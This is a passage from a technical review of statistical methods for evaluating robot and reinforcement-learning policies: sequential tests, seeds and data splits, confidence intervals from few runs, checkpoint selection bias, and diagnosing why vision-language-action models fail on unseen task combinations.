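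On real robots, sharing configurations is harder because someone has to rebuild each scene. Gläßer and colleagues calculate how much sharing reduces the number of configurations needed when a configuration's difficulty affects both robots equally. With the values of B and W used above and ten attempts per configuration, detecting a true difference of 10 points would take 38 configurations per robot if each robot had its own, and 22 if they shared them. With one attempt per configuration, sharing would only reduce the number from 232 to about 216, because most of the variation would come from luck within a configuration. Matching the exact starting positions as well would remove part of that luck.

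Gläßer and colleagues also warn that developers may tune their robots to a fixed set of shared scenes, so they suggest sharing only some of the configurations. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a simulator of industrial robot tasks, recommends that evaluators compare policies on the same declared scenes and state how they sampled and weighted those scenes.

### Stopping early when robot trials are costly

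A simulator can run 25,600 episodes overnight, but a laboratory with one robot may manage 50. Checking robot results after every few trials and stopping once the difference looks significant invalidates the usual significance tests. If two policies are equally good, a single test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time, but checking at ten evenly spaced points raises the risk to about 19%.

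Sequential tests account for repeated checking. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one called STEP for trials that end in success or failure. The evaluator sets the maximum number of trials in advance, and STEP calculates which results justify stopping at each point while keeping the total risk of a false alarm at the chosen level. In a towel-folding experiment, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. When two other policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, STEP reached no decision, which is reasonable for a difference that small.

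Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial credit and rewards on a bounded scale. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running total X that starts at 1. After each trial of both policies, it updates

X ← X · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policy, between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how much to stake on each trial. If X reaches 20, the evaluator stops and concludes that the new policy is better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each trial that only the new policy wins multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such wins without a loss are enough. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. N-SCORE adjusts ξ as it goes, using only earlier trials.

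On five real-robot tasks with a budget of 500 trials, STEP needed 376 trials using binary success and N-SCORE needed 286 using partial credit. Part of this reduction comes from comparing average progress, which is easier than comparing success rates. A policy can make more progress on average without finishing the task more often, so an evaluator who cares about finished tasks should still test success.

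Two other approaches get more out of a small number of trials. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several policies at once. Ranking five policies involves ten pairwise comparisons, and if the permitted risk of error is divided equally among them, each comparison needs more trials to settle, so *AnyRank* moves unused risk from one comparison to another. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to estimate how well a policy works in reality.

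STEP and N-SCORE both assume that trials are independent and come from the same distribution. In a grid of kitchens and chores, an evaluator can meet this assumption by drawing an unseen pair at random for every trial and running both policies on it. Finishing all the trials in kitchen 1 before moving to kitchen 2 would be quicker, but the test might then stop before the policies had been tried in any other kitchen.

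## Repeating training over seeds and comparing methods

STEP and N-SCORE compare finished policies, which is enough for choosing between two trained robots. Choosing between two training methods is harder, because repeating training with the same method produces a different policy with a different success rate.

### Four sources of chance

If a researcher repeats a whole experiment, the success rate on unseen pairs could change for four reasons. One is the choice of checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights from some point during training.

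| Source of chance | What changes | Conclusion that requires varying it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Initial weights, data order, exploration | One method is better than another |
| Evaluation seed | Starting positions and other chance events in the test | This trained agent succeeds this often |
| Draw of the split | Which pairs the agent trains on | The method handles unseen pairs at this density, whichever pairs it trained on |
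| Choice of checkpoint | The moment in training at which the researcher tests the agent | The score is typical of a trained agent and not of one lucky moment |

A company installing one trained robot needs many evaluation seeds but only one training seed, since it won't train that robot again. A paper that recommends a method needs several training seeds, because its readers will train their own agents.

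Results tables can make the two kinds of seed look alike. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) has coding agents write policies as programs and tests the programs in variants of two games "over 100 episodes per seed across three seeds". The three seeds could be three separately written programs, or one program run from three sets of random starting conditions. Only three separate programs would provide evidence about how reliably the coding agent writes good ones.

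A training seed doesn't fully determine a run's result either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained one algorithm 100 times on 26 Atari games, then repeated the runs with the same 100 seeds. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because graphics processors don't always carry out operations in the same order. The number of independent runs is therefore what matters. Giving two methods the same training seeds doesn't pair their runs the way shared starting positions do.

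Hu and colleagues chose their 144 seen pairs at random and trained every method with three seeds. They don't say in the paper or its supplement whether they redrew the split for each seed, but they describe a single training set of 144 pairs, so they probably kept the split fixed. If so, their standard deviations include variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of training pairs.

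The difference could be large. Suppose a new split typically changes a method's average by 4 points and a new training run changes it by 1.5. The mean of three runs on one split then has a standard error of about 0.9 points as an estimate for that split, but about 4.1 points as an estimate for splits in general. Using a different split for each run would reduce the second error to about 2.5 points without extra training.

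Redrawing the split matters most in sparse grids, where one draw may connect all the mazes and tasks and another may leave them in separate groups. To compare methods, researchers should train each of them on the same set of splits, so that an easy draw helps them all. With nine runs per method, the average is most precise when each run uses a different split. Using three splits with three runs each makes the average less precise but shows how much of the variation comes from the split.

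### Intervals from three runs

For each method, Hu and colleagues report a mean and a standard deviation, s, over n = 3 training runs. If the scores of repeated runs follow a bell curve, the 95% interval is

mean ± t · s/√n.

The multiplier t would be 1.96 if the true standard deviation were known. An estimate from three numbers is so rough that t rises to 4.30, which makes the half-width 4.30/√3 ≈ 2.5 times s.

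| Method | Success on unseen pairs | Standard deviation | Half-width | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynPo | 82.1% | 1.5 | 3.7 | 78.4% to 85.8% |
| Concatenation | 66.1% | 2.6 | 6.5 | 59.6% to 72.6% |
| Task-only policy | 41.5% | 1.4 | 3.5 | 38.0% to 45.0% |
| Modules | 30.4% | 20.1 | 49.9 | −19.5% to 80.3% |

These figures assume that the published standard deviations use n − 1 in the denominator. If they use n, the default in some software, the intervals should be 22% wider.

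Three runs are enough to separate SynPo from concatenation, but not the modular network from the task-only policy. SynPo and concatenation differ by 16 points, with an interval of about 11 to 21 using Welch's calculation, which allows each method its own spread. The task-only policy leads the modular network by 11 points, but the interval for that lead runs from about −39 to 61. If the averages and spreads stayed the same, that interval would exclude zero only after about 16 runs of each method.

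A success rate can't be negative, so the modular network's negative lower limit suggests that its runs don't follow a bell curve. On seen pairs, its three runs had a published mean of 50.9% and a standard deviation of 33.8 points, so at least one must have scored 70% or more. Hu and colleagues report that the best modular runs did about as well as concatenation, which scored 69%. These results can all be roughly right only if two runs scored about 70% and the third about 12%. If so, no run scored near the mean, and the useful finding is that this method sometimes fails to train.

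Successor features scored 0.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0, but three training runs are too few to make this result certain. A method that learned the tasks in half of its training runs would still fail in all three one time in eight.

The seen-unseen gap needs its own interval. SynPo's gap is 1.2 points, which is large compared with the chance variation between test episodes, so these agents probably have a small gap. To tell whether SynPo as a method has one, we would need to know how much the gap varies between runs, and Hu and colleagues don't publish the scores of single runs. If runs that do well on seen pairs also do well on unseen ones, the gap's standard deviation could be as low as 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 points. If the two scores move in opposite directions, it could be as high as 2.0. The half-width is therefore between 2.5 and 5 points, and the interval includes zero either way.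 For concatenation, with a gap of 2.9 points, the half-width could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.4, so whether its interval includes zero depends on the missing scores.

### How many runs are enough

The half-width shrinks quickly at first, from 9.0 standard deviations with two runs to 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured the practical effect in *CRAX*. CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks in which an agent must earn reward while keeping some quantity, such as contact with hazards, below a limit. Its fast simulator let them train eight methods 20 times on each of eight tasks.

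On average, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds helped less, and Tomilin and colleagues chose ten for their main results. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where it was still about 30% with 20 seeds because the agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

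Three seeds can also produce similar scores by luck. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, and the three scores showed no sign of a problem. Even when scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of three runs is less than half the true value about 22% of the time.

CRAX has no held-out pairs, so its figures are only a rough guide for tests of recombination. Scores may well vary more on unseen pairs than on seen ones. SynPo's standard deviation was 1.5 points on unseen pairs and 0.5 on seen ones. Concatenation and the task-only policy also varied more on unseen pairs, though three runs are weak evidence for that too.

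Pan used 20 training seeds for each of seven methods in TAPE, the test with a row of 32 cells and a hidden update rule. Every trained agent faced both familiar and held-out rules, so Pan could calculate the drop separately for each seed:

dᵢ = success on familiar rules − success on held-out rules, for seed i.

Resampling these 20 differences 2,000 times gives a paired bootstrap interval. Pairing each agent's two scores narrows the interval when agents that do well on familiar rules also do well on held-out ones. For DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, success fell from 7.3% on familiar rules to 4.8% on held-out ones, and the interval for the drop was 2.4 to 2.7 points. Three runs would not be enough to distinguish a drop this small from random variation if their scores varied as much as SynPo's.

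The spread between training runs also includes some chance variation from the test episodes. Pan tested each agent for 20 episodes on each of 30 held-out rules at three checkpoints, or 1,800 episodes in total. At a success rate of 4.8%, chance in those episodes alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points. The published interval for DQN implies a standard deviation between seeds of about the same size, so the 20 agents may have been almost equally good on held-out rules. If so, adding test episodes would have narrowed the interval with less compute than adding training runs. In SynPo, by contrast, most of the spread came from differences between the trained agents. Each run had 25,600 test episodes on unseen pairs, so chance in testing would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, compared with the 1.5 points observed between runs.

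Pan's intervals apply to one division into familiar and held-out rules. Pan also compared five divisions, three random and two chosen to cover a wide variety of rules, and reported how each method's success on held-out rules varied across them. This check was sensible because the default division happened to put 22 chaotic rules among the 30 held-out ones, and a different division could change the scores more than a different training seed would.

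### Summarising many pairs and many runs

Papers in deep reinforcement learning usually report between three and ten runs. To find out how far conclusions from so few runs can be trusted, Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs. The results suggested, for example, that the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher. They also propose several tools for reporting results, most of which need some adjustment for a grid of environment-task pairs.

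The stratified bootstrap computes intervals by resampling runs independently for each game, because the Atari experiments train a separate agent for each one. In a grid, each training run produces one agent that is tested on every pair, so a bad run can lower all 256 unseen scores together. Resampling runs independently for each pair would average out this shared effect. If runs differed only by a shift common to all pairs, the interval would be √256 = 16 times too narrow. Resampling whole runs, each with all its pairs, avoids this problem, and Pan does the same with whole seeds.

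Three runs are still too few when whole runs are drawn. A resample consists of the lowest run three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the 95% interval extends from the lowest run to the highest. The range of three runs contains the true median only 75% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues found that stratified intervals over all 26 games were reliable with about ten runs, whereas intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30. A grid is more like a single game, because its pairs share their training runs. With fewer runs, the interval based on t is safer, provided the runs don't split into successes and failures as the modular network's apparently did.

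The **interquartile mean** discards the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest. In Atari, this prevents one game from dominating the average, since some algorithms score more than 50 times the human level on a single game. This protection is much less necessary for a grid of success rates, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

In a grid, the interquartile mean also discards the pairs that a test of recombination should find. With 256 unseen pairs and three runs, it ignores the lowest 192 of the 768 scores, so an agent could fail completely on 64 pairs in all three runs without affecting the result.

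In Hu and colleagues' matrix for 20 seen pairs, SynPo's mean success rate over all 100 cells, seen and unseen, is 45%, and the interquartile mean is 39%. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter of cells, which have success rates of 20% or less, so it would still be 39% if SynPo had never succeeded in any of those 25 cells.

**Performance profiles.** A profile gives the share of scores above each possible threshold, so it keeps the failures in view. For two of the matrices that Hu and colleagues publish, again with seen and unseen cells together, part of the profile is:

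| Success rate above | Share of cells, 20 seen pairs | Share of cells, 40 seen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 80% | 21% | 69% |

Doubling the number of seen pairs removed nearly all the weak cells, which the means of 45% and 89% don't show. Each cell probably averages only ten test runs, so chance widens both profiles somewhat. A profile also doesn't show which pairs fail. Two agents could have the same profile even if one fails at every task in two mazes and the other fails at scattered pairs, and they would need different remedies.

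Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 100%, this is the failure rate. A lower target is more useful in a grid because pairs that exceed it can't compensate for weak ones. Against a target of 80%, the average shortfall is 38 points in the matrix for 20 seen pairs and 2 points in the matrix for 40.

**Probability of improvement.** This is the chance that a random run of method X beats a random run of method Y on a random task:

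P(X > Y) = (1/M) Σ P(Xₘ > Yₘ),

where M is the number of tasks, or of unseen pairs in a grid. With three runs of each method, every pair provides nine comparisons. On Procgen, the suite of arcade-style games, Agarwal and colleagues found that several published improvements had only a 50% to 70% probability of beating the earlier method. One had 40% to 50%.

Probability of improvement ignores the size of each difference. If method X is 1 point better on 200 unseen pairs and 80 points worse on the other 56, its probability of improvement can be as high as 78%, although its average is about 17 points lower. The measure is best reported next to the difference in means. Its confidence interval should come from resampling whole training runs, since the 256 pairs don't provide 256 independent comparisons.

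### Choosing a checkpoint without using the test pairs

Success rates fluctuate during training, so researchers must choose which checkpoint to report. Choosing the checkpoint that scores highest on unseen pairs inflates the result, just as keeping the best of many short tests did for the policies trained on synthetic data. With 100 test episodes per checkpoint, as in Hu and colleagues' learning curves, the best of 20 checkpoints that all had a true success rate of 82% would score about 89%.

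Running the chosen checkpoint again on fresh episodes removes this kind of luck, but some checkpoints really are better than others on these particular unseen pairs. If their true averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 is nearly 4 points above a typical one. Someone training an agent for pairs that can't be tested in advance has no way to identify that checkpoint, and it may not be the best one for a different set of pairs.

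The inflation doesn't cancel out when every method gets the same treatment, because methods with erratic learning curves gain the most. It can even reverse a ranking. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the CURL paper reported its Atari algorithm's highest score from ten evaluations during training and compared it with ordinary scores for DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far above CURL. The SUNRISE paper took the best of eight hyperparameter settings (choices made before training, such as the learning rate) separately for each game, which could explain much of SUNRISE's lead over DER.

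Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. In one CRAX task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping limit ε from 0.3 to 0.1. This raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking a method that had scored higher. A comparison is therefore fair only if every method gets a similar amount of tuning.

Tuning requires a third set of pairs for validation. In the 20 × 20 grid, a researcher could keep the 144 training pairs, use 56 of the other 256 to choose checkpoints and hyperparameters, and test once on the remaining 200. If pairs were independent, testing on 200 instead of 256 would increase the sampling error by only about 13%. The test pairs remain zero-shot because they aren't used to train the agent or to choose between versions of it.

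Validation pairs must also be unseen combinations. Success on seen pairs can keep rising while an agent gets worse on unseen ones, which is probably what happened when PPO overfitted the concatenation network. Whether PPO appears to help could therefore depend on when that run is stopped. The validation pairs should also be as hard as the test pairs. If kitchen 10 is used for testing and appears in training with only one chore, a second kitchen with the same restriction could supply the validation pairs.

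A fixed rule for choosing which checkpoints to report is a simpler option when there is nothing to tune. Pan evaluated agents on both familiar and held-out rules every 10,000 steps, but always reported the average of the last three evaluations. Seeing the held-out scores during training does no harm if they can't affect which checkpoints are reported.

Hu and colleagues don't mention validation pairs or a rule for choosing checkpoints. The supplement's caption for the main GridWorld results reads "Performance of the best model for each method". "Best" could mean the best checkpoint of each run, the best hyperparameters, or the best version of each method, such as concatenation with rather than without the classification losses. It can't mean the best of the three training runs, since the table gives means and standard deviations over all three. It is also unclear from the caption whether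 "best" means best on seen or unseen pairs.

SynPo's 16-point lead over concatenation is probably too large for checkpoint selection to explain. Selection could more easily have distorted the small gap between seen and unseen pairs. If Hu and colleagues chose checkpoints by their success on unseen pairs, a true gap of 4 or 5 points could have shrunk to the published 1.2.

### A reporting checklist

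- The number of training runs, with the score of every run on seen pairs and on unseen pairs
- The number of runs that failed to learn even the seen pairs
- The list of seen and unseen pairs, how the researchers drew it, and whether they redrew it between runs
- The number of test episodes per pair, and whether all methods started from the same states
- The rule for choosing checkpoints and hyperparameters, the pairs used for that choice, and the number of settings tried for each method
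- An interval for each difference between methods and for each seen-unseen gap, with a statement of which sources of chance it includes
- The success rate of every pair in every run

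## Finding out why unseen pairs fail

A robot may fail to wash a plate in kitchen 1 because it doesn't know the kitchen well, washes plates badly everywhere, ignores part of the instruction, or ends one step in a position from which it can't begin the next. Each fault needs a different remedy, but the average success rate on unseen pairs doesn't show which one is responsible. Researchers can narrow down the cause by comparing success rates for each environment and each task, training comparison agents without some of the information, changing the instruction while keeping the scene fixed, and recording what the agent does instead of the instructed task.

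### Rows and columns of the success matrix

If success is low for every chore in kitchen 1, the kitchen is probably the cause, and if it is low for washing plates in every kitchen, the chore probably is. The success rate expected from the kitchen and chore alone is the kitchen's average plus the chore's average, minus the average for the whole grid. With a kitchen at 60%, a chore at 70% and a grid at 80%, the expected rate for the pair is 50%. An actual rate of 10% would point to a problem specific to the combination. The averages should exclude seen pairs, which would inflate the averages for the kitchens and chores that have the most of them.

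A row or column may be weak only because few of its pairs were used in training. In the success matrix that Hu and colleagues published for SynPo with 20 seen pairs, the task with the lowest average success (27%) is "orange, then red", the only one SynPo had practised in just one maze. After training on 40 pairs, SynPo averaged 89% on that task, the same as its average for the whole grid. The maze with the highest average after training on 20 pairs (70%) had the lowest after training on 40 (81%). These averages include seen pairs, but they suggest that the choice of training pairs mattered more than any fixed difficulty of the maze or task. Adding a few training pairs in the weak rows and columns would be a sensible first remedy.

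### Agents without the maze or the instruction

Success rates don't show which information an agent used. To find out, researchers can train a second agent without some of the information the first one had and compare their scores. If the second agent does about as well, the first may not be using the missing information.

The task-only policy in GridWorld is such an agent, because it has no maze embedding. But it can still see the walls in the 3 × 3 cells around it. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the agent's view restricted to its own cell and the positions of the treasures, so that it can discover a wall only by failing to move through it.

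| Method | Seen pairs, ordinary view | Seen pairs, restricted view | Unseen pairs, ordinary view | Unseen pairs, restricted view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynPo | 83.3% | 80.9% | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| Concatenation | 69.0% | 56.8% | 66.1% | 51.8% |
| Task-only policy | 64.1% | 16.4% | 41.5% | 6.1% |

These figures come from the supplement. The main paper reports 66.1% for concatenation on unseen pairs in the restricted view, but that is concatenation's score with the ordinary view, so the supplement's 51.8% is probably correct.

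Without a view of the walls or a maze embedding, the task-only policy succeeds mainly when the treasures are nearby. SynPo loses only about 5 points on unseen pairs, so it must have stored much of each maze's layout during training. It can also use a layout learned on some tasks to carry out a task it hasn't practiced in that maze. This is better evidence of recombination than the 82.1% in the ordinary view, where the agent can work out part of its route from the walls around it.

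In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the corresponding test for instructions. They trained a vision-language-action model on camera images with the instructions masked, and compared it with the same design trained on both images and instructions.

| Test | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
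| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long sets, each scene goes with one task, so a robot can succeed by recognising the scene. LIBERO Goal has ten tasks in the same scene, and 9.8% is about what a robot would score by picking one at random. A success rate above 90% on the other sets is therefore no evidence that a robot follows instructions.

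Lian and colleagues call this habit a vision shortcut, and explain it with an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

Here v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known. I(ℓ; a | v) measures how much knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action, and vice versa, once the image is known. If every scene has only one task, the right-hand side is zero, and the agent cannot learn from the recordings how the instruction should change the action.

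Their remedy trains the model with and without access to the instruction, and rewards internal representations that help predict the instruction better than the image alone does. It raised success from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa, and from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulator whose images look unlike the training recordings. On SimplerEnv, the image-only model scored close to zero, although it had fitted its training data fairly well. A shortcut based on familiar scenes evidently fails when the scenes look different, even if each still allows only one sensible task.

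Masking an input only at test time takes less compute than training a second agent without it, but the result is harder to interpret. Performance could drop because the agent relies on that input or because the masked input is unlike anything in its training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (Salimpour and Hazara, 2026) reports both tests for robots that had to avoid obstacles. Versions of the model GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 8% of runs with a colour camera alone, 30% with added depth images and 58% with a laser scanner as well. Masking the scanner's readings in the last version sharply reduced its performance. Together, the tests suggest that GR00T relies on the scanner.

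A finer version of the test masks one part of the image at a time. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) blurs random patches and measures how much the predicted action changes. It calculates what share of the most influential patches shows irrelevant background, and reports that this share predicts how well a policy generalises. But the measure could miss a robot that chooses a plate by looking at the cube in its gripper, because the cube counts as relevant to the task.

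### Changing the instruction and recording the mistake

When several tasks are possible in one scene, a researcher can keep the scene fixed and change the instruction. *Same Scene, Different Task* does this with LIBERO Goal, where six of the ten tasks involve putting an object on or in a target. The paper recombines these objects and targets into five new tasks. For example, a robot trained to put the wine bottle on the rack and the bowl on the stove has to put the wine bottle on the stove. The paper tests four robot models that their developers had already fine-tuned on LIBERO. The models average between 89% and 97% on the six familiar tasks.

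For the new combinations, the paper records which of the original ten tasks the robot completed, if any:

| Model | Instructed task | Familiar task with the same object | Familiar task with the same target | Another familiar task | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% | 0.5% | 38.1% |
| π0.5 | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| π0-FAST | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 33.7% |
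| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 1.9% | 31.3% |

When a robot mistakenly completed a familiar task, that task shared its object or target with the instruction at least 97% of the time. A task picked at random from the ten would match only about a quarter of the time. These robots therefore use part of the instruction and otherwise repeat familiar behavior.

The type of mistake suggests what to fix. π0.5 usually picks up the right object and takes it to a familiar place, so it needs training that varies the destination for each object. π0 more often puts the wrong object on the right target. The last column includes failures earlier in the run, such as a missed grasp, which better attention to the instruction wouldn't fix. Nearly all of π0-FAST's 19.5% success rate comes from one combination. It put the cream cheese on the plate in 88% of attempts but succeeded at most 8% of the time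 on each of the other four.

The opposite test keeps the instruction and moves the objects. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests on the four LIBERO sets. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, π0.5 succeeded in 0% to 1% of attempts and LangForce in 10% to 48%. When the objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, π0.5 did better on every set, succeeding in 8% to 38% of attempts, compared with 2% to 11% for LangForce. Training a robot to depend more on the instruction may therefore make it worse at adjusting to what it sees, and a researcher who changed only the instruction would miss this.

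Xu and colleagues propose a different order of training. The part of the model that generates movements first learns only from images and actions, and instructions are added afterwards. After the whole model was fine-tuned, it averaged 27% across all eight tests, compared with 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5. Evidently, a robot can start training without instructions and still learn to follow them.

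### Four cubes and four plates

*Same Scene, Different Task* (October 2026) also contains a training method called CRAFT and a benchmark built to expose such habits. In the benchmark, a table holds a cube and a plate in each of four colours. Each robot model trains on 50 demonstrations of each same-colour combination, such as placing the blue cube on the blue plate. The test covers the other 12 combinations, with 50 starting states for each.

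Standard full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights, succeeds almost every time on the demonstrated combinations and almost never on the rest:

| Model | Full fine-tuning, demonstrated | Full fine-tuning, new | Best other method, new | CRAFT, demonstrated | CRAFT, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100.0% | 8.4% | 66.5% | 99.0% | 84.2% |
| π0 | 100.0% | 2.8% | 12.7% | 94.0% | 64.3% |
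| GR00T N1.7 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 13.1% | 99.0% | 72.1% |

The paper attributes the failures to a vision shortcut, but the robots must be using at least one colour word in the instruction. Every scene contains all four cubes and all four plates, so a robot without an instruction would complete the right demonstrated task only about a quarter of the time.

The four demonstrated combinations form a diagonal split, in which each cube goes on the plate of the same colour. A robot told to "pick the blue cube and place it on the blue plate" therefore needs only one of the two colour words. It could read the cube's colour, then look at the cube in its gripper and go to the matching plate. Each cube also starts in the same quarter of the table as its matching plate, so taking the cube to the nearest plate would probably work too. These rules fit the demonstrations as well as the intended one does, and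 more demonstrations of the same four combinations would not determine what to do with a blue cube and a green plate.

In one real-robot example, the fully fine-tuned π0.5 is told to put the blue cube on the green plate but puts it on the blue plate. The paper doesn't count how often this happens in the simulated benchmark's failures. If most robots put the right cube on the plate of the same colour, that would support the explanation that they use only the cube's colour from the instruction. If they picked up the cube that matches the instructed plate, they would be using the plate's colour.

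One of the other methods fine-tunes the model on single skills and gives it one skill at a time, so the robot no longer has to pick the right colour word out of two. The robot still succeeded in only 13% to 26% of attempts at new combinations. Misreading a two-colour instruction can't explain those failures, but the sight of the held cube or an unfamiliar position could.

The other method also trains a model without instructions, and uses it to exaggerate the instruction's effect:

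action = a_v + ω(a_vℓ − a_v).

Here a_v is the prediction from the image alone, a_vℓ is the prediction from image and instruction, and ω sets the strength. Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary model. For a version of π0.5 fine-tuned with fewer adjustable weights, raising ω from 1 to 5 increased success on new combinations from 46.3% to 66.5%. With the same approach, π0 and GR00T reached only 6.8% and 4.9%, perhaps because the plate's colour affected their predictions too little for amplifying that effect to help.

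### How CRAFT trains on combinations nobody demonstrated

CRAFT tries to make "place on the green plate" mean the same thing whichever cube the robot is holding. The training combines several parts:

1. A vision-language model finds the moment in each demonstration when picking ends and placing begins. Every frame then has a skill label, such as "place on the green plate".
2. The robot model computes a skill representation from the image and the instruction, and a state representation from the image alone. The part that generates movements receives only these two.
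3. Training swaps skill representations between demonstrations. A representation from another demonstration of the same skill should predict the recorded movement well, and one from a different skill should predict it badly.
4. Training then combines a recorded image with an instruction for a new combination. Suppose the robot is holding the blue cube and the changed instruction names the green plate. No recording shows the right movement. CRAFT computes the skill representation for this image and instruction, inserts it into a recorded moment when the robot was placing the green cube on the green plate, and trains it to produce the movement recorded there.
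5. If the changed word concerns a later step, the current movement should stay the same. While the robot is still reaching for the blue cube, a change from the blue plate to the green one leaves the original movement as the target.

For the swaps, let s be minus the prediction error, scaled by the typical size of the target. The loss is

−log [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ))],

where s₊ comes from the same skill, each s₋ from a different skill, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when the same skill predicts the movement much better than the others do.

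Both kinds of changed instruction are necessary. With the swaps alone, π0.5 succeeded on 0.3% of attempts at new combinations. The success rate was 0.4% with added changes to later steps, 14.7% with added changes to the current step, and 84.2% with both. GR00T showed the same pattern.

CRAFT works by assuming that the right movement depends on the current skill and the scene but not on later steps. The demonstrations can't supply this assumption. It suits cubes and plates, but it would fail for a cup that the robot should grasp by the handle before pouring and by the rim before putting it on a shelf. The method also requires the steps to come in a fixed order.

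CRAFT's results are less strictly zero-shot than those of full fine-tuning. CRAFT has no recordings of the 12 held-out combinations, but their instructions appear in its training and contribute to weight updates. This isn't a problem for someone who can list every instruction in advance. To test whether the robot can handle a combination whose instruction wasn't in its training, researchers could leave some of the 12 out of the changed instructions and test on those.

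The reported variation also leaves out differences between training runs, because the three seeds behind each figure are evaluation seeds for a single trained checkpoint. Each method's result comes from the best of six checkpoints, selected by success on the same held-out test episodes that are reported. Neither limitation could plausibly explain a rise from 8% to 84%, but both matter more for the 18-point lead over the exaggeration method on π0.5.

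In a real-robot test, two versions of π0.5, one trained with full fine-tuning and the other with CRAFT, learned from 20 demonstrations of each same-colour combination. Each version succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at those combinations. On the other 12 combinations, the fully fine-tuned version succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts (95% Wilson interval 8% to 26%) and the CRAFT version in 43 of 60 (59% to 81%), so the difference between these two trained models is clear.

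CRAFT's results for each combination help explain the remaining failures. The blue cube with the green plate is among the weakest combinations for all three models, so something about that pair, such as the route between them, may be hard. The red cube with the green plate reaches 90.7% with π0.5 but only 30.7% with GR00T, which suggests that the problem there is the model rather than the pair.

A harder benchmark adds a button to press, with two colours for each of the three steps. The robots train on the all-red and all-blue combinations and are tested on the other six. CRAFT succeeds in 62.6% of attempts with π0.5, 40.7% with π0 and 31.9% with GR00T, compared with at most 1.1% for full fine-tuning. GR00T succeeds mainly on two combinations, a red cube with a blue plate and button, and a blue cube with a red plate and button. A robot that identified the cube's colour correctly but always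 treated the plate and button as having the same colour would succeed on only those two, for an average of 33%. GR00T may therefore have learned to handle the cube's colour separately from the other two, but not to handle the plate's and button's colours separately from each other.

### Failures between one step and the next

A robot can also understand the instruction but fail because the second step begins in an unfamiliar position. Zhang and colleagues investigated this with RoboCombine, their benchmark of two-step tasks. A model fine-tuned on whole sequences achieved 40.0% ordered success on its training sequences and 7.7% on new ones. That drop alone doesn't show whether the robot misunderstood the new sequences or couldn't carry them out.

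To separate these causes, one experiment gave models trained only on single tasks the correct answers to parts of the problem. The robot received either the full two-step instruction, the steps one at a time in the correct order, or the steps in order with the exact moment to switch. Motus, the best of four models, succeeded in 10.0%, 17.4% and 19.7% of episodes respectively, and π0.5 in 0.3%, 0.8% and 1.6%. Even with perfect information about what to do and when, the robots failed in at least 80% of episodes, so most of the remaining failures must come from carrying out the steps.

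Motus performs each skill well on its own, placing a container on a plate in 98% of attempts and turning a switch in 84%. If the two steps didn't affect each other, it should complete both about 82% of the time, but it failed in all 20 attempts. Zhang and colleagues call the cause a start state gap. Training on single tasks always begins from a standard position, whereas the second step of a sequence begins wherever the first one ended.

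They checked this by moving the robot's arm back to its standard position between steps. This raised ordered success from 2.6% to 9.5%, so the arm's position explains part of the problem. Training from randomly disturbed starting positions reached only 4.2%. The extra training that reached 18.2% started from positions late in successful demonstrations, which probably resemble how the arm and objects are arranged after a finished step.

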